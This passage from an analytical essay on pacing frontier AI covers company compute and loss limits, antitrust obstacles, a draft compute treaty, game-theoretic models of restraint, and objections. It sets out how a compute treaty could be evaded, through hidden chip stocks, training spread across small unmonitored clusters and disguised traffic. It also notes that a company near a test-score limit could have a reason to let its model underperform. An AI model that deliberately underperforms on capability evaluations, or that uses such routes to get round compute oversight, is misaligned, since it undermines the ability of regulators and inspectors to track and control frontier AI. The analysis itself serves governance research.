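Kaplan's objection is convincing against a limit on loss alone. A limit on test scores would catch the gains from reinforcement learning, but Lorica notes that many tests of capability have become obsolete while loss has stayed useful. A company near the limit would also have a reason to let its model do badly on the tests. Companies would probably need both measures, along with outsiders who can see how the numbers were produced. Kaplan's post includes a role for evaluators working inside the companies. OpenAI's two essays do not mention such evaluators, although Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment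 to admit them.

Anthropic has also adopted a limit on its own. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Older models can still help during the wait. If a developer finished a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep its AI-assisted research one model generation behind, whereas a 14-day wait would change little.

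### Antitrust law

AI companies that agree with competitors to slow development may be breaking the law, though each can legally slow down on its own. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree simply to limit output, American courts usually rule the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits. The biologists who halted gene-splicing experiments before the Asilomar conference did not have this problem, because they were not selling competing products.

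Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way. Delaying a dangerous technology would be a better purpose than delaying a useful one, but the 1978 ruling gives companies little room to argue that competition itself is the danger.

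In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development and said American companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including those by Amodei and Altman.

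The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement. Companies do not break the Sherman Act by each deciding independently to slow down, even if they expect rivals to follow. Favourable replies to an essay are weak evidence of a deal, and both companies kept releasing stronger models in the months after the alleged agreement. But a company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damages, so its lawyers may tell it not to discuss the pace of development with rivals. Pachocki's version of the plan may be safer because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. However, it is hard to see how the companies would set common limits without talking to each other.

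Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Critics worry that a few leading companies, once free to coordinate, could also protect their prices or shut out newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly notes that Amodei's company was leading the race when he proposed slowing it.

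Antitrust guidance would help only partly. The Justice Department can tell a company in writing whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, but its letter does not stop customers from suing. In Europe, companies have had to judge for themselves since 2004 whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei would have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

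Companies would be legally safer asking Congress to slow all of them. American courts protect joint lobbying from antitrust suits, and if a statute sets the limits, the companies don't need an agreement with each other. Amodei (2026) moves in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves AI. An American statute would still not cover Chinese developers, so any delay longer than the American lead would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

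### A draft treaty on compute

The most developed plan for a treaty is a 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of more advanced AI. Barnett, who works there too, uses it as the basis for a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Under this plan:

- states forbid any training run above a set amount of compute;
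- owners of AI chips move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres;
- devices on or around the chips show whether anyone is using them for forbidden training;
- inspectors track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites;
- states restrict research that would make the compute threshold less effective;
- each state enforces these rules at home and lets the others verify that it does.

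Under the plan, people could keep using existing models. It focuses on training because a frontier model may need up to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, since training leaves copies on many chips.

If governments did not trust the monitoring devices, they could switch chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips were off. Cheating would be hard, but the chips could not be used for legitimate purposes either. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

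### How a compute limit could fail

The simplest way to break the agreement is to hide chips. Smugglers leave no reliable records, governments may stockpile chips before the rules take effect, and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres. A fairly small hidden stock would be enough. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year, so roughly 8,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time. That is about 1% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025.

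Developers might also spread one training run across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. If the limit were 16 H100s, a single cluster could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, but 500 of them linked over the internet could together reach 10²⁶ if the technique worked well enough. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns such training produces. Lowering the limit would mean inspecting more people, however, and a capable adversary might disguise the traffic.

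Better algorithms are the most serious problem, because they make even one small cluster more powerful and nobody can withdraw them once they are known. Training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today requires 500 times as much computation as the 16-chip cluster can supply. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, the cluster catches up in about 5.7 years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, the high end, the cluster catches up in 18 months.

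Kaplan's December post makes these numbers look worse, because it discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a frontier model takes only 10²⁵ operations, the 16-chip cluster catches up in 3.6 years at the slow rate and in less than a year at the fast one. Most of these models also fall below California's legal threshold for a frontier model.

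*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. That is a fair reading of the word "most", so the most capable models could be harder to build with hidden chips than these calculations suggest. But a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ would already have missed models that advanced the frontier.

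Negotiators could design the threshold to fall over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a panel of experts that would lower it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. This works only until the threshold falls to the size of clusters that inspectors cannot find. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research, and Barnett suggests that governments keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can now advance the frontier, so governments might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. Governments would lose this advantage if AI systems could do the research themselves.

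The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, finds the surveillance needed to stop all secret research "extremely scary in itself". He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but not for decades. He relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, which is near the slow end of Barnett's range. At that rate, a cheat with 1% of the leader's compute would take about four and a half years to match a leader who has stopped. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, the cheat would take 13 or 14 months. A pause could slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less compute for experiments, so the faster rate may be too pessimistic, but Carlsmith's estimate of a few years is no longer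 cautious.

### When the limits would end

A government deciding whether to join a treaty will want to know how it can leave and what would make the limits unnecessary. Finke considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps. Finke says the condition for each step should, in order of priority, reflect the real danger, leave governments free to change their minds, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. For example, anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. If developers expected the treaty to lapse, they would also spend the last year preparing to race.

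A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might dislike its verdict. As a compromise, Finke recommends limits that last for a fixed period, while a new organisation set up at the start works out the conditions for safe development.

Governments could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. The notice period is slightly longer than in the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. It might still be too short, because a country could secretly prepare a training run before giving notice.

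### What governments have said

No government has endorsed a compute treaty. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two presidents met again in November, in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

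Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes both the United States and China. But the announced subjects do not include a cap on training, and a country could meet commitments on all of them without delaying any model.

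These steps could still make limits easier to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles, but limits on AI may be needed sooner than that.

### When restraint is stable between two countries

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that cooperation may be easier than that. In his example, a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

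To compare the choices, suppose the country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a world neither dominates at 0.75, and extinction at 0. These values are invented, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's. If the country races alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If only its rival races, it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both go slow, it gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If both race and each is equally likely to win, it gets the average of 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.35.

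| | Rival goes slow | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slow** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **Country races** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The country should match its rival, since going slow gives it 0.675 rather than 0.5 if the rival goes slow, and racing gives it 0.35 rather than 0.2 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

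With these numbers, a country should go slow if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections can be useful if they raise each side's confidence to at least that level. Carlsmith adds that a government may bring about a race by announcing that its rival is bound to cheat.

Other beliefs change the result:

- If a country values a world led by its rival at nearly zero, going slow together is worth 0.45 and racing alone is still worth 0.5. It will race whatever the rival does, and the situation really is a prisoner's dilemma.
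- If slowing down reduces the risk only to 40%, going slow together is worth 0.45 and racing wins again. With the original values, mutual restraint is stable only if it brings the risk below about 33%.
- If a government thinks its own superintelligence carries a 5% risk, racing alone is worth 0.95. No agreement could offer it as much.
- If both sides build superintelligence and either one's failure would kill everyone, the chance of survival is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and racing against a racing rival is worth 0.15. Letting the rival go ahead is worth 0.2, so each side should hold back whatever the other does.

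The American and Chinese governments probably do not share Carlsmith's probabilities. Trump has repeatedly opposed international control of AI, and neither government has suggested that it puts the risk of extinction near 50%. On this model, evidence that changed their view of the risk would improve the chances of an agreement more than better inspections would.

### Objections to slowing AI, and the replies

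Delay has drawbacks even if every country complies. About 60 million people die each year, 0.75% of the world's population, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith also puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, at about 0.1%. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He expects the first few years of extra safety research to achieve that easily. The same reasoning counts against requiring formal proof of safety before lifting a pause, because the later years might reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

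Amodei thinks pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Carlsmith accepts that an agreement between the United States and China would be hard to reach, but thinks people rely too much on current politics, which could change as AI disrupts more lives. He cites the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. This shows what governments can do when they agree that there is an emergency, but the Allies had a visible enemy, and their example does not make governments more likely to agree about AI.

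Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI models without building any, as the FAA does with aircraft. An international inspector, however, would have to see an American developer's methods to judge whether its next model was safe, and the United States would assume that Chinese inspectors were passing them to China. Governments might respond by merging their projects into one, or the strongest country might impose limits on everyone else by force. Either way, very few people would control the most powerful AI. Supporters of restraint reply that an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government dominant. They suggest dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving the rules an expiry date. These precautions seem more useful against a slow accumulation of power than against a government that already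 has military superiority.

Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. A treaty that froze every country in place would avoid this in principle, but in practice a country that was behind could use the time to catch up, and might learn the leader's methods through inspections. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Amodei proposes seeking safety agreements with China while keeping export controls on chips. The controls protect the lead, but they give China less reason to trust that the agreements are about safety.

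Finally, progress may build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after a three-year pause developers could get 27 times as much from the same chips, before counting any new ones. Society would then have to adapt to several years of progress within months. Kaplan raises a similar problem for company limits, since developers could spend the wait finding better ways to train. Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke and Carlsmith both prefer, would spread the change out. But developers would have a growing incentive to break the agreement, because the forbidden models would become cheaper to build and easier to hide each year.
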